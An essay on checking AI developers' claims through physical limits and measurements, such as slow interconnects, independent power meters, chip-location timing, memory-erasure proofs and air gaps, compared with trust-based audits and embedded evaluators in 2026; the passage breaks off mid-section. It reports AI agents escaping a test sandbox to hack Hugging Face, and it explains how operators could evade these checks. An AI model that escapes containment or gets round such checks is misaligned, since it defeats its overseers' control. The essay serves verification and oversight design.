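# Verifying AI Behaviour by Physical Constraints Instead of Trust in Developers

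## Trust in developers and the argument for physical verification

Physical verification of artificial intelligence means checking claims about AI systems using physical limits and measurements on the machines that run them. Examples include a network cable too slow to carry a model out of a building in any useful time, and a power meter that an outside inspector owns and has fitted to a data centre's supply line. The idea borrows from arms control, where inspectors use seals, cameras and instruments because the states they inspect may have reasons to mislead them. Most of the work is still at the stage of proposals and laboratory tests. It attracts interest because governments, customers and rival companies currently learn nearly everything they know about a powerful AI system from the company that built it.

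### Machines, parties and claims

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. Following the recipe takes an enormous number of operations, each a single addition or multiplication. Engineers run these operations on accelerators, which are chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), that perform many operations at once.

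Training sets the model's parameters. The accelerators repeatedly run the model on a huge body of text, compare its predictions with the actual text, and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce the error. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text (a word or a piece of one), and inference takes two operations per parameter for each token the model reads or writes.

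Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text would take about 6 × 10^24 operations. One accelerator sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second would need about 475 years to do this, and 10,000 of them would need about seventeen days. At 700 watts per chip, the 10,000 accelerators would draw 7 megawatts, not counting cooling. Generating a 500-token answer with the finished model would take about 10^14 operations, or a quarter of a second on one accelerator at the same rate, though chips seldom reach that rate during inference.

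The developer is the company or state body that builds the model, and the operator runs the hardware. They are often the same company, though a developer may rent machines from a cloud firm. The verifier is the outside party that wants to check on them, such as a regulator or another government under a treaty. In most schemes, the operator first declares what work its hardware did, and the verifier then looks for evidence that contradicts the declaration.

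An operator may make claims about the amount of computation, its kind or its content. "No training run at this site exceeded 10^25 operations" is a claim about amount, using the threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. "These accelerators did only inference in March" is a claim about kind, and "The model gave nobody usable help with a pathogen" is a claim about content. A count of operations could settle the claim about amount without showing whether the accelerators were training a model or serving one. Evidence that distinguishes training from inference may still not show what the model wrote.

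### What auditors take on faith

Outsiders now check all these kinds of claims mainly through trust-based assurance, which is confidence based on what the developer says, shows or allows others to see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) grades audits of "frontier" developers, whose models are at or near the state of the art, by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, auditors have deeper access and need to trust the developer less.

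| Level | Length and access | What the auditor still takes on faith | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of the model, some internal documents | The company's statements, largely at face value; the absence of undisclosed systems and training runs | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to key systems, samples of logs, records of how the company allocated its computing power, staff interviews | That the sampled areas are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
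| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | That the monitoring works as intended, that nobody has tampered with the hardware before delivery, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware itself, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | That no wholly new evasion technique exists and that well-studied cryptography holds | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

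Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They want every frontier developer to undergo at least AAL-1 and the leading few to reach AAL-2 soon. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and both 2027 dates in the table assume that significant investment begins soon. They estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 engagement would cost $300,000–$600,000 and that AAL-3 or AAL-4 would cost several million dollars a year.

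For physical verification, the important division is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Audits at the two lower levels can catch mistakes and sloppiness, but they are much less likely to catch fraud. An AAL-2 auditor may reproduce a sample of the company's internal tests, read its decision records and confirm that the model being audited is the one customers use, and still miss a training run that the company never mentioned. According to Brundage and colleagues, finding such a run requires compute accounting, the systematic tracking of how computing power was used. Because this is technically hard, auditors at the lower levels will probably have to take claims about it on trust.

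Where the stakes were very high, even an AAL-3 audit would not satisfy a rival who believed that the company would take any opportunity to deceive. AAL-4 is meant to satisfy such a party, in uses as demanding as checking an agreement between the United States and China on baseline safety and security standards. Its proposed methods are largely physical. Inspectors arrive at the building unannounced, laboratories take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and chips produce attestations, which are statements about their own state signed with a secret key held inside them. The worth of an attestation depends on who made the chip and who can get at the key. The most demanding form of auditing therefore already depends on somebody being able to verify hardware.

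### The case for auditors

The stronger argument for trust-based methods is that risk can arise in parts of a company that an audit does not examine. This argument does not assume that companies are honest. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an audit is right about the thing it examined but wrong about the company. A developer maintains many models at once, and an internal research model may have broader permissions and weaker controls than the well-guarded public product. An unchanged model can become more dangerous when an engineer relaxes a filter or connects a new tool. Components that are safe on their own can be unsafe in combination. A company may also defend its public service well and its stored weights badly, and at least two frontier companies have already had research-related intellectual property stolen.

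An instrument attached to the building would detect hardly any of this. Relaxing a filter, for example, does not add a measurable load to a 7-megawatt supply. An auditor with access to the release checklist can find out that the filter was relaxed, who approved the change, and whether the company's rules allowed it. Staff interviews may reveal a habit of cutting corners that no document records, which would help the auditor decide how much to trust the documents.

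Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) applies the argument to when models are tested as well as where. Apollo, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, says that outsiders have usually examined the last version of a model shortly before release. Some of the worst risks may arise much earlier, while the developer is using the model internally. Many of these risks depend on the procedures and controls around the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every deployment and what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. Apollo therefore proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access equivalent to an employee's.

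Another reason to send people in is that some evidence about a model's safety must be kept secret. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish some of this evidence because it would help attackers or competitors, but evaluators can read it in confidence and publish their conclusions.

In May 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026). Part of Anthropic's case rested on a survey of how people used the model. METR judged that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, citing its sample size, coarse questions and framing, as well as earlier METR research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The flaw was in the report's argument, so someone had to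 read the argument to find it. Anthropic deserves some credit for the fact that this criticism is public.

The people who make this case have a stake in it, since Apollo and METR do the kind of work they recommend and members of both co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. But the argument about where the risk lies does not depend on who makes it, and it would hold even if every meter worked perfectly.

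### How trust fared in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's safety conditions for itself, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change required no deception. An auditor can verify that a company follows its policy, and an instrument might help where the policy concerns computation, but neither can stop the company from rewriting a policy that only it controls.

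Over the summer, autonomous agents built by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. OpenAI and other companies later admitted further cases of models acting outside their bounds. California has since sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general alleges in the suit that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has yet weighed the allegation. Apollo draws the narrower lesson that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face behaviour, because it arose much earlier in development.

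The US government responded with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a single page of voluntary commitments, and the president called the approach "self-policing". The page lists four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common auditor and sets no common testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves.

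The White House's AI task force then formally adopted its charter in mid-October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December, its members met the accord's six signatories, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the White House published the first dates. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company agreed to form an internal team and hire its own external auditor by 31 December 2026, and committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim to have" a board committee meet by that January date. None of these dates had passed when the White House announced them, so the accord had not yet produced any findings.

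Pledges to admit embedded evaluators have progressed further, but unevenly. In September Anthropic promised to admit them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do the same, with "employee-like access". On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR had begun work. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

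These terms are good, but they apply to only one evaluator. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, the biosecurity group reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August risk report, is in that tier. A few days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Both companies also choose their own reviewers.

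OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Depending on the assessment, they may receive unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring records, and may talk with researchers. METR, for instance, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access.

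It is disputed whether this amounts to an employee's level of access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that nobody had access to OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

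Apollo's publication terms show how detailed such an agreement can be. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the work's conditions and limits publicly as an essential part of the deal. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish something it learned from talking to an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out these terms, welcomes the choice of evaluators and concludes that the arrangement plausibly meets the White House accord but falls short of Altman's pledge. Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact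 for two of the outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, and is one of three safety employees the company has since dismissed. He reached a similar verdict, calling the September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

On the scale of Brundage and colleagues, both programmes look like AAL-2 with some features of a higher level. That would be real progress in a year when AAL-1 was the best available. METR's position at Anthropic comes closest to AAL-3, but an AAL-3 auditor would have full access to every model and authority to examine any decision, and METR does not see the architecture. Both programmes share the assumption that defines AAL-2. The evaluators work on the company's premises and read the company's systems, and they would struggle to find a cluster of accelerators that did not appear in those systems.

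### The argument in four premises

The case for physical verification starts from that difficulty. It has four premises:

1. Computation uses or emits something physical.
2. A verifier can read or cap that physical quantity without relying on anyone's reports.
3. The reading or the cap confines the operator's activity tightly enough, even when the operator is trying to hide.
4. The activity so confined is the behaviour that matters.

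If all four hold for a claim, a verifier can be confident in it without trusting the developer. The four are very different kinds of statement, and the evidence for them comes from different sources.

Premise 1 is physics, and almost nobody disputes it. The seventeen-day training run imagined above draws 7 megawatts throughout, nearly all of which leaves the chips as heat. Its 10,000 accelerators have to exchange data continually through cables with limited bandwidth. An operator who renames the project or falsifies its logs still has to supply the same amount of electricity.

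Whether premise 2 holds depends on engineering and on institutions. Power draw is physical, but a figure for it on the operator's own dashboard is still a report. To get a reading that does not depend on reports, the verifier needs an instrument that the operator does not control, on a line that carries all of the power, and a way to get the result out of the building unaltered. Instead of trusting the developer, the verifier then has to trust whoever built, installed and guards the instrument, which helps only if those people have no stake in the result.

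Premise 3 concerns an operator who tries to deceive the verifier. Suppose the operator of the 10,000 accelerators declares a month of inference at full load but secretly uses 1,000 of the chips for training. The hidden run would produce the invented model in about 174 days, and the meter would show the declared 7 megawatts throughout. To detect the training, the verifier would have to know how much power the declared inference should have needed, with an error of less than 10%, or find a feature of the power draw that reveals training and that the operator cannot disguise. Researchers have tried both approaches, and some of their tests include operators who deliberately reshape the power draw. Results from tests with a cooperative operator support premises 1 and 2 but have little bearing on premise 3.

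Premise 4 concerns relevance, and it is harder to support for some claims than for others. For a claim about amount, legislators may already have settled the question. If a law restricts training runs above 10^25 operations, compliance depends on the number of operations, and whether that number is a good proxy for danger was debated when the law was drafted. A claim about kind needs a further reason to care about the difference between training and inference. The premise looks weakest for a claim about content. A 500-token answer takes the same quarter of a second of accelerator time whether it explains a vaccine or a weapon, so measuring power more precisely would not help tell them apart.

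The premises must all hold for the same claim. Showing that a meter bounds the amount of computation at one site does not show what the outputs contain or how much computation happens at another site. An auditor who reads safeguards and decision records is closer to the behaviour that matters than a verifier with a meter, but depends heavily on the company for access, whereas the verifier depends on the company for much less.

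### How tight is tight enough

Premise 3 needs a standard for "tightly enough", and certainty is too strict because no instrument would meet it. Cryptographers faced a similar choice when designing protocols that let parties who distrust one another compute something jointly without revealing their private data. For a long time, they proved such protocols secure mainly against two kinds of participant. A semi-honest participant follows the rules but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it receives. A malicious participant may do anything. Assuming that participants are semi-honest is too trusting for many purposes, but protecting against malicious ones can require a great deal of computation and communication.

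In *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell defined an intermediate kind of participant, the covert adversary, which is willing to cheat in any way it can but does not want to be caught. They had in mind companies and institutions that cannot risk the embarrassment and loss of reputation that exposure brings. A protocol against such an adversary must guarantee that the honest parties detect an attempt to cheat with at least a stated probability, which Aumann and Lindell call the deterrence factor, but it need not make cheating impossible.

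Whether a given probability deters anyone is then a matter of arithmetic. Write p for the chance of detection, C for the cost to the operator of exposure, and G for its gain from cheating. Cheating does not pay, on average, when

p × C > G.

Suppose that an undeclared training run would be worth $50 million to an operator and that exposure would cost it $1 billion in fines, lost contracts and lost permission to operate. The threshold is $50 million divided by $1 billion, or 5 per cent. A verifier who detects only one such run in ten imposes an expected loss of $100 million, twice the gain, and a calculating operator leaves the run alone. (This assumes that the operator keeps the $50 million after exposure. If it forfeits the gain as well, the threshold falls slightly, to about 4.8 per cent.)

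This is encouraging for physical methods, since an instrument that misses nine violations in ten may still be an adequate deterrent, even though it would be useless as proof of innocence. Repeating a check can also help. If a check has a 1 per cent chance of catching the run on any given day, and the days are independent, it has a 26 per cent chance of catching it at least once in thirty days. But the days may not be independent, because an operator who has found a way to make training look like inference can use it again the next day. Thirty readings that all fail for the same reason provide no more evidence than one.

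The chance of detection in the formula, p, is also smaller than the chance of an alarm, because a strange reading is rarely enough to justify a billion-dollar penalty. The verifier has to follow it up, perhaps with an inspection. If an instrument flags half of all violations and the follow-up proves one in five of those, p is 10 per cent. An instrument that also flags a lot of innocent work will overload the inspectors and lower p further.

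Somebody has to impose the cost of exposure, and better measurement cannot make up for a missing penalty. The White House accord is voluntary, so a signatory that missed its dates would face criticism and perhaps unhappy customers. If C were $20 million instead of $1 billion, the operator in the example would go ahead even if detection were certain (p = 1).

The model also assumes that whoever decides to cheat bears the consequences. This fits reasonably well when a company's board is considering a secret training run. It fits less well when a small group of employees acts alone, and it does not fit the Hugging Face attack, in which the AI agents acted and OpenAI bore the consequences.

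At the other extreme, an operator, perhaps a state, expects a decisive advantage from one undeclared run. G may then exceed any penalty that outsiders could credibly threaten, in which case no value of p will deter the operator. Brundage and colleagues design AAL-4 for something close to this case. It requires auditors to detect violations quickly, before significant harm occurs, even when highly resourced parties exploit every opportunity to cheat. A physical check that catches one hidden run in ten would more than satisfy the covert model but fall far short of AAL-4.

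## Limits and measurements that rest on physics

Nobody doubts premise 1, that computation uses or emits something physical, such as electricity. But a verifier needs a more specific physical fact, one that makes a particular violation impossible, very slow or visible. Researchers have proposed several, and each works only if the installation also meets other conditions, such as having no second cable.

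### What counts as physical

A physical limit is a cap built into the installation that makes some activity impossible or very slow, such as a cable that can carry only 1 megabit per second. A physical measurement is a reading of power, current, emissions, traffic or delay, taken by a device that the operator does not control. A limit holds even when nobody is watching the traffic, as long as somebody checks periodically that it is still in place. A measurement doesn't prevent any activity, but the verifier can compare it with the operator's declaration.

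Software settings can imitate a physical limit. An administrator can configure a fast network port to send no more than 1 megabit per second, and the traffic will then look just like traffic on a slow cable. But the port can still carry 400 gigabits per second, and anyone who gains the administrator's privileges can remove the limit with one command and reinstate it an hour later. To replace a slow cable, somebody has to bring a fast one into the room, and a camera can record the visit.

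A chip's signed attestation is only as trustworthy as the chip and its key, so it is not a physical limit or measurement either. Some proposals use such keys to impose a cap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses encrypting the links between accelerators, which could show which chips work together and limit how many can. The effect would be similar to that of a slow cable, but it would last only as long as the chips resisted tampering, and the paper lists robust tamper protection as an open problem.

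The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 shows why the distinction matters. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, in an environment that was supposed to contain them. The agents got out because there was a working route to the outside world and only software blocked it. Such software is useful and usually works, but it consists of rules that a computer applies, and skilled hackers are good at finding flaws in such rules. The agents could not have escaped this way from a machine with no route out.

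### Slow links between groups of chips

An interconnect cap limits how fast groups of accelerators can exchange data. It exploits a difference in the traffic that training and inference need.

Developers train large models on thousands of accelerators. They usually use data parallelism, in which each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the text. At each step, every group computes a small correction to every parameter, and the groups must exchange and average these corrections before they continue. The traffic between groups therefore grows with the size of the model. A group of chips that answers users' questions only has to receive and send text.

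Illustrative round figures show the size of the difference. A model with a trillion parameters, at 2 bytes each, produces 2 terabytes of corrections per step. A link of 1 gigabit per second carries 125 megabytes per second, so one exchange takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. Sending text takes far less bandwidth. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, 17 bits are enough to identify each token, so 10,000 tokens per second need 170,000 bits per second.

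In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) turn this difference into an inspection scheme. They would wire accelerators into "pods" of 128, with links of at least 400 gigabits per second inside each pod and about 1 megabit per second between pods. An inspector could confirm the arrangement without seeing any code, data or model weights. They base their example on Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model that Meta trained largely in groups of 128 H100 chips, with a training step every 6.2 seconds.

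| Activity or link | Data per second, each way, for one pod |
|---|---|
| Ordinary data-parallel training | 131 gigabytes |
| Gigabit Ethernet cable, for comparison | 125 megabytes |
| Training adapted to slow links (assumed) | 13.1 megabytes |
| Proposed cap | 125 kilobytes (1 megabit) |
| Text inference | 85 kilobytes |

The top figure is the size of the corrections, about 812 gigabytes, divided by 6.2 seconds. The bottom figure is the data rate for a pod assumed to read 40,000 tokens a second at 17 bits each. The top figure is about 1.5 million times the bottom one.

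A determined operator would instead use methods researchers have found for training over slow links, which involve exchanging corrections less often and compressing them. Scher and Thiergart assume that each technique cuts the required data rate a hundredfold, which brings it down to 8.12 gigabytes every 620 seconds. They then set the cap about a hundred times lower than that. They call the adjustment rough and a large source of error.

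With the same two savings, a gigabit link would no longer prevent training in the round-number example. The trillion-parameter model's groups would exchange 20 gigabytes every hundred steps, which the link would carry in 160 seconds. A hundred steps at Llama's pace take over ten minutes, so the exchange could run in the background with almost no delay. A verifier who approved ordinary office cabling on the basis of the "4.4 hours per step" figure would therefore have approved a cluster capable of training. At 1 megabit per second, the same exchange would take 44 hours.

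The operator could also divide the model, putting some layers in each pod and passing intermediate results from one pod to the next. This method, called pipeline parallelism, needs much less traffic than data parallelism, but each token travels as a list of numbers instead of a 17-bit label. If the list has 5,000 numbers of 16 bits each, the capped link passes 12.5 tokens a second. Scher and Thiergart allow for a further hundredfold improvement from compression and similar techniques, which gives 1,250 tokens a second, compared with about 2.6 million for the original Llama run.

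The cap prevents a large training run spread across many pods, or makes it extremely slow, but a pod can still train a model by itself. At the rate of 4 × 10^14 operations per second used earlier, a pod of 128 accelerators training continuously would need about six years to reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations. The cap is therefore a fairly good check on a claim about the amount of computation, as long as the legal threshold stays where it is. If better algorithms make a dangerous model trainable with a hundredth of the computation, 128 chips may be enough to train it.

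All of this assumes that the slow cable is the pod's only connection to the outside. A wireless link of 500 megabits per second, roughly the speed of a 5G phone connection, could let a pod join a distributed run, so Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. They also want cameras, random inspections and some control over the supply of cables, in case a fast cable is falsely labelled as slow.

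The cap also needs occasional exceptions, because loading the Llama model into a pod at 125 kilobytes per second would take about 75 days. The proposed equipment would therefore have a physical switch, visible to an inspector, that allows high-speed transfers perhaps once every 48 hours. An operator could misuse these transfers to exchange corrections. But at Llama's pace, training would run for nearly 28,000 steps in 48 hours, whereas Scher and Thiergart assumed an exchange every hundred steps, so this misuse seems to offer little benefit with the methods they considered.

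Changes in how developers train models are harder to deal with. If most of the work of training becomes generating text for the model to learn from, the slow links will hardly impede it, because generating text is inference. The cap may also be too low for the legitimate output of models that produce images or video. Scher and Thiergart still rate the feasibility of interconnect caps as high, with less than two years of development needed, and they present their specific numbers as a demonstration. The most important test would be for a skilled team to try to train a large model through the capped links, and this has not been done.

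### Locating a chip by the delay of its reply

No signal travels faster than light. A verifier can use this to check where a chip is, by sending it an unpredictable message from a server at a known place (a "landmark") and timing the signed reply. If the reply arrives after a time t, the distance d to whatever sent it satisfies

d ≤ c × t / 2,

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. The division by two allows for the journey there and back. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the responder within 1,500 kilometres. Signals in glass fibre travel at only about two-thirds of the speed of light, which would shrink the circle to 1,000 kilometres, but a cautious verifier uses the larger figure because radio links are faster than fibre.

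The method is attractive because an operator can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it look nearer. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. If the landmark were in Kuala Lumpur, the nearest part of China would be the island of Hainan, about 1,900 kilometres away. A reply from there would take more than 12 milliseconds, so a reply within 10 milliseconds would rule out China, though not Singapore or much of Thailand. A reply after 15 milliseconds would be inconclusive, because the chip could be in Hainan or on a congested network in Malaysia.

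Satellite positioning is a poor alternative because its signals are too weak to reach chips inside a data centre and are easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early comparison of methods from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also judged delay-based schemes the most promising.

The speed of light limits how far away the responder can be, but it does not identify the responder. The landmark identifies the chip by a secret key stored inside it. If a smuggler's chip were in China, a relay computer in Kuala Lumpur would not hide that, because the relay would have to fetch each signature from the chip, which would add a detectable delay. But a smuggler with a copy of the key could put it in a cheap computer near the landmark, and that computer would keep answering promptly and correctly indefinitely.

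Scher and Thiergart call protecting this key the main security issue for location checks. The 2026 *Summary* of their work by MIRI, their employer, adds that current chip security was not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose replacing the key with small peculiarities of each GPU's hardware, which would be harder to copy. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

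For now, a location check combines a physical measurement of delay with an attestation of identity, and an attacker will target whichever is easier to defeat. The attestation key may be safe enough from an ordinary smuggler, but it may not be safe from a state with a chip laboratory.

### Location checks in products and law

Location checks have come closer to everyday use than interconnect caps because the United States wants them for another purpose, keeping advanced chips out of China. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared the available methods and preferred delay-based checks backed by physical inspections. It found the cost feasible but not trivial, and expected the checks to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive. It also warned that the method's shortcomings had received too little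 attention. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET figures that put the best accuracy at about 20 miles, which is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart. The checks also don't show who is using a chip, so they would not detect a Chinese company renting a chip located in Malaysia and using it over the internet.

Nvidia, which designs most of these accelerators, already has a product called Fleet Intelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes it as software that customers install themselves, which gathers data from the chips, including their health and inventory, and estimates their location partly from network delay. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*, citing Reuters, reports that the location feature combines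 the chips' attestations with the delay in their communication with Nvidia's servers.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud providers specialising in AI would have to use the tool. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is Nvidia's own count, and Voltgrid News notes that nobody outside the company has checked it. Nvidia gave no start date and no list of chip models. The attestations work only on its two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

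Fleet Intelligence relies on a physical measurement, but a verifier would want to know who takes it. If a landmark server times the reply, the customer can only make its chips look farther away, but if the customer's own software did the timing, the customer could report any delay it liked. It also matters who runs the servers. Nvidia sells the chips and has its own interest in the result, and CSET recommends that a certified third party operate the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

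The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require some form of tracking for advanced chips sent abroad. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman cosponsoring the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do the tracking. He said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Foster's account, relaying an interview in MIT Technology Review.

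Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent the bill needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has done every year for half a century.

The Chip Security Act may not lead to any physical measurements, even if it becomes law. The version that a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including delay-based checks and "periodic on-site audits or inventories." *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text and objects that an operator who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence first. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits to prevent this. The department would have up to a year after enactment to impose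 the requirement.

### Full memories and missing cables

A memory erasure check shows that a machine is not storing hidden data, such as a half-trained model. Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik described one for small devices in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010). The verifier sends the device enough random data to fill its memory, then a key. The device must use the key to compute a short code from everything it has received. Random data cannot be compressed, so a device that kept any of its old contents would not have room for all the new data and could not produce the right code.

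For an accelerator with 80 gigabytes of memory, the verifier would send 80 gigabytes of random data. The check works only if the verifier knows how much memory the operator can really use. A server also has disks and memory outside its accelerators, and the operator could move the hidden model there during the test, or store the random data there and fetch it when the key arrives. Moving all 80 gigabytes takes 1.6 seconds at 400 gigabits per second. The verifier therefore has to disconnect everything else, fill every memory in the machine, or demand an answer before the data could arrive from elsewhere. A correct code shows only that the machine held no hidden model at that moment, which would suit an inspector who wanted to empty a pod before a declared job began.

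An air gap, which leaves the machine with no network connection, is simpler. It rules out attacks and escapes over a network, because a signal needs a path. Data usually crosses the gap on a portable drive that someone carries. A person who takes ten minutes to carry a 2-terabyte model out of the building has moved data at about 27 gigabits per second, far faster than the gigabit cable in the earlier example. An air gap therefore needs guards and searches at the door, as well as an inspector who looks for hidden radios. It also prevents the machine from serving customers, so it suits dangerous tests and the storage of weights better than ordinary business. If the machine needs some connection, a cap on outgoing data can still slow the theft of weights.

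### Safety from physical law and proof

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro propose a much more ambitious use of physical law. They consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people in every area. Such a system might find flaws in any ordinary software and talk its way past any guard, but no level of intelligence would let it break the laws of physics or produce a valid proof of a false statement. They conclude that safety should rest on these two limits, and they call this the only path to controllable AGI.

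Tegmark and Omohundro propose specifying precisely what a system must never do, then requiring a mathematical proof that its software and hardware comply. Finding the proof might take an AI of superhuman ability, but a short, simple program that people can inspect is enough to check it, so nobody has to trust the proof's source. They would also use hardware that operates only if someone has proved that it meets set conditions, and that destroys its secrets if someone tampers with it.

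If this worked, it would remove almost all need to trust developers. Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols. A proof about a real machine needs premises that describe the machine and its surroundings, and people have to get those premises by measurement and approximation, which are not proof. For the harms that matter most, such as an engineered disease, the description would have to include human biology in more detail than anyone can supply. Even with a good description, somebody would have to keep inspecting the physical machine to make sure it still matched.

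For example, it is easy to prove that a slow cable carrying 125 kilobytes per second can move at most 10.8 gigabytes a day, but the proof does not rule out a second link behind the rack.

Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) with many others. The paper came out a few months before Dickson's essay and already concedes the logical point. It defines a guarantee as a proof relative to a "world model", a mathematical description of how the AI affects its surroundings. The remaining disagreement is about how good such a description can be, which depends heavily on the claim. Proving that a pod cannot exchange 2 terabytes in a day requires a description of one room, while proving that a system will never help to cause a pandemic requires a description of much of the world.

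Dickson's objection is therefore strong against the hope of proving an AGI safe and much weaker against an interconnect cap, whose premises an inspector can check with a torch and a cable tester. It still applies, though, because the verifier's description of the installation can become false the day after a flawless inspection. The smuggler with a copied key and the employee with a drive in a pocket both make it false without breaking any physical law.

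## When a physical reading does not depend on what is reported

Premise 2 is that a verifier can read or cap a physical quantity without relying on anyone's reports. But an electricity reading, for example, usually reaches the verifier through a sensor, a chip, some software and a network connection, each of which belongs to someone. A reading is independent if no one with an interest in the result can alter it unnoticed.

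### Developer, machine and model

The developer is the most obvious source of reports that may be false, because it produces the logs, declarations and dashboards and has an interest in the result.

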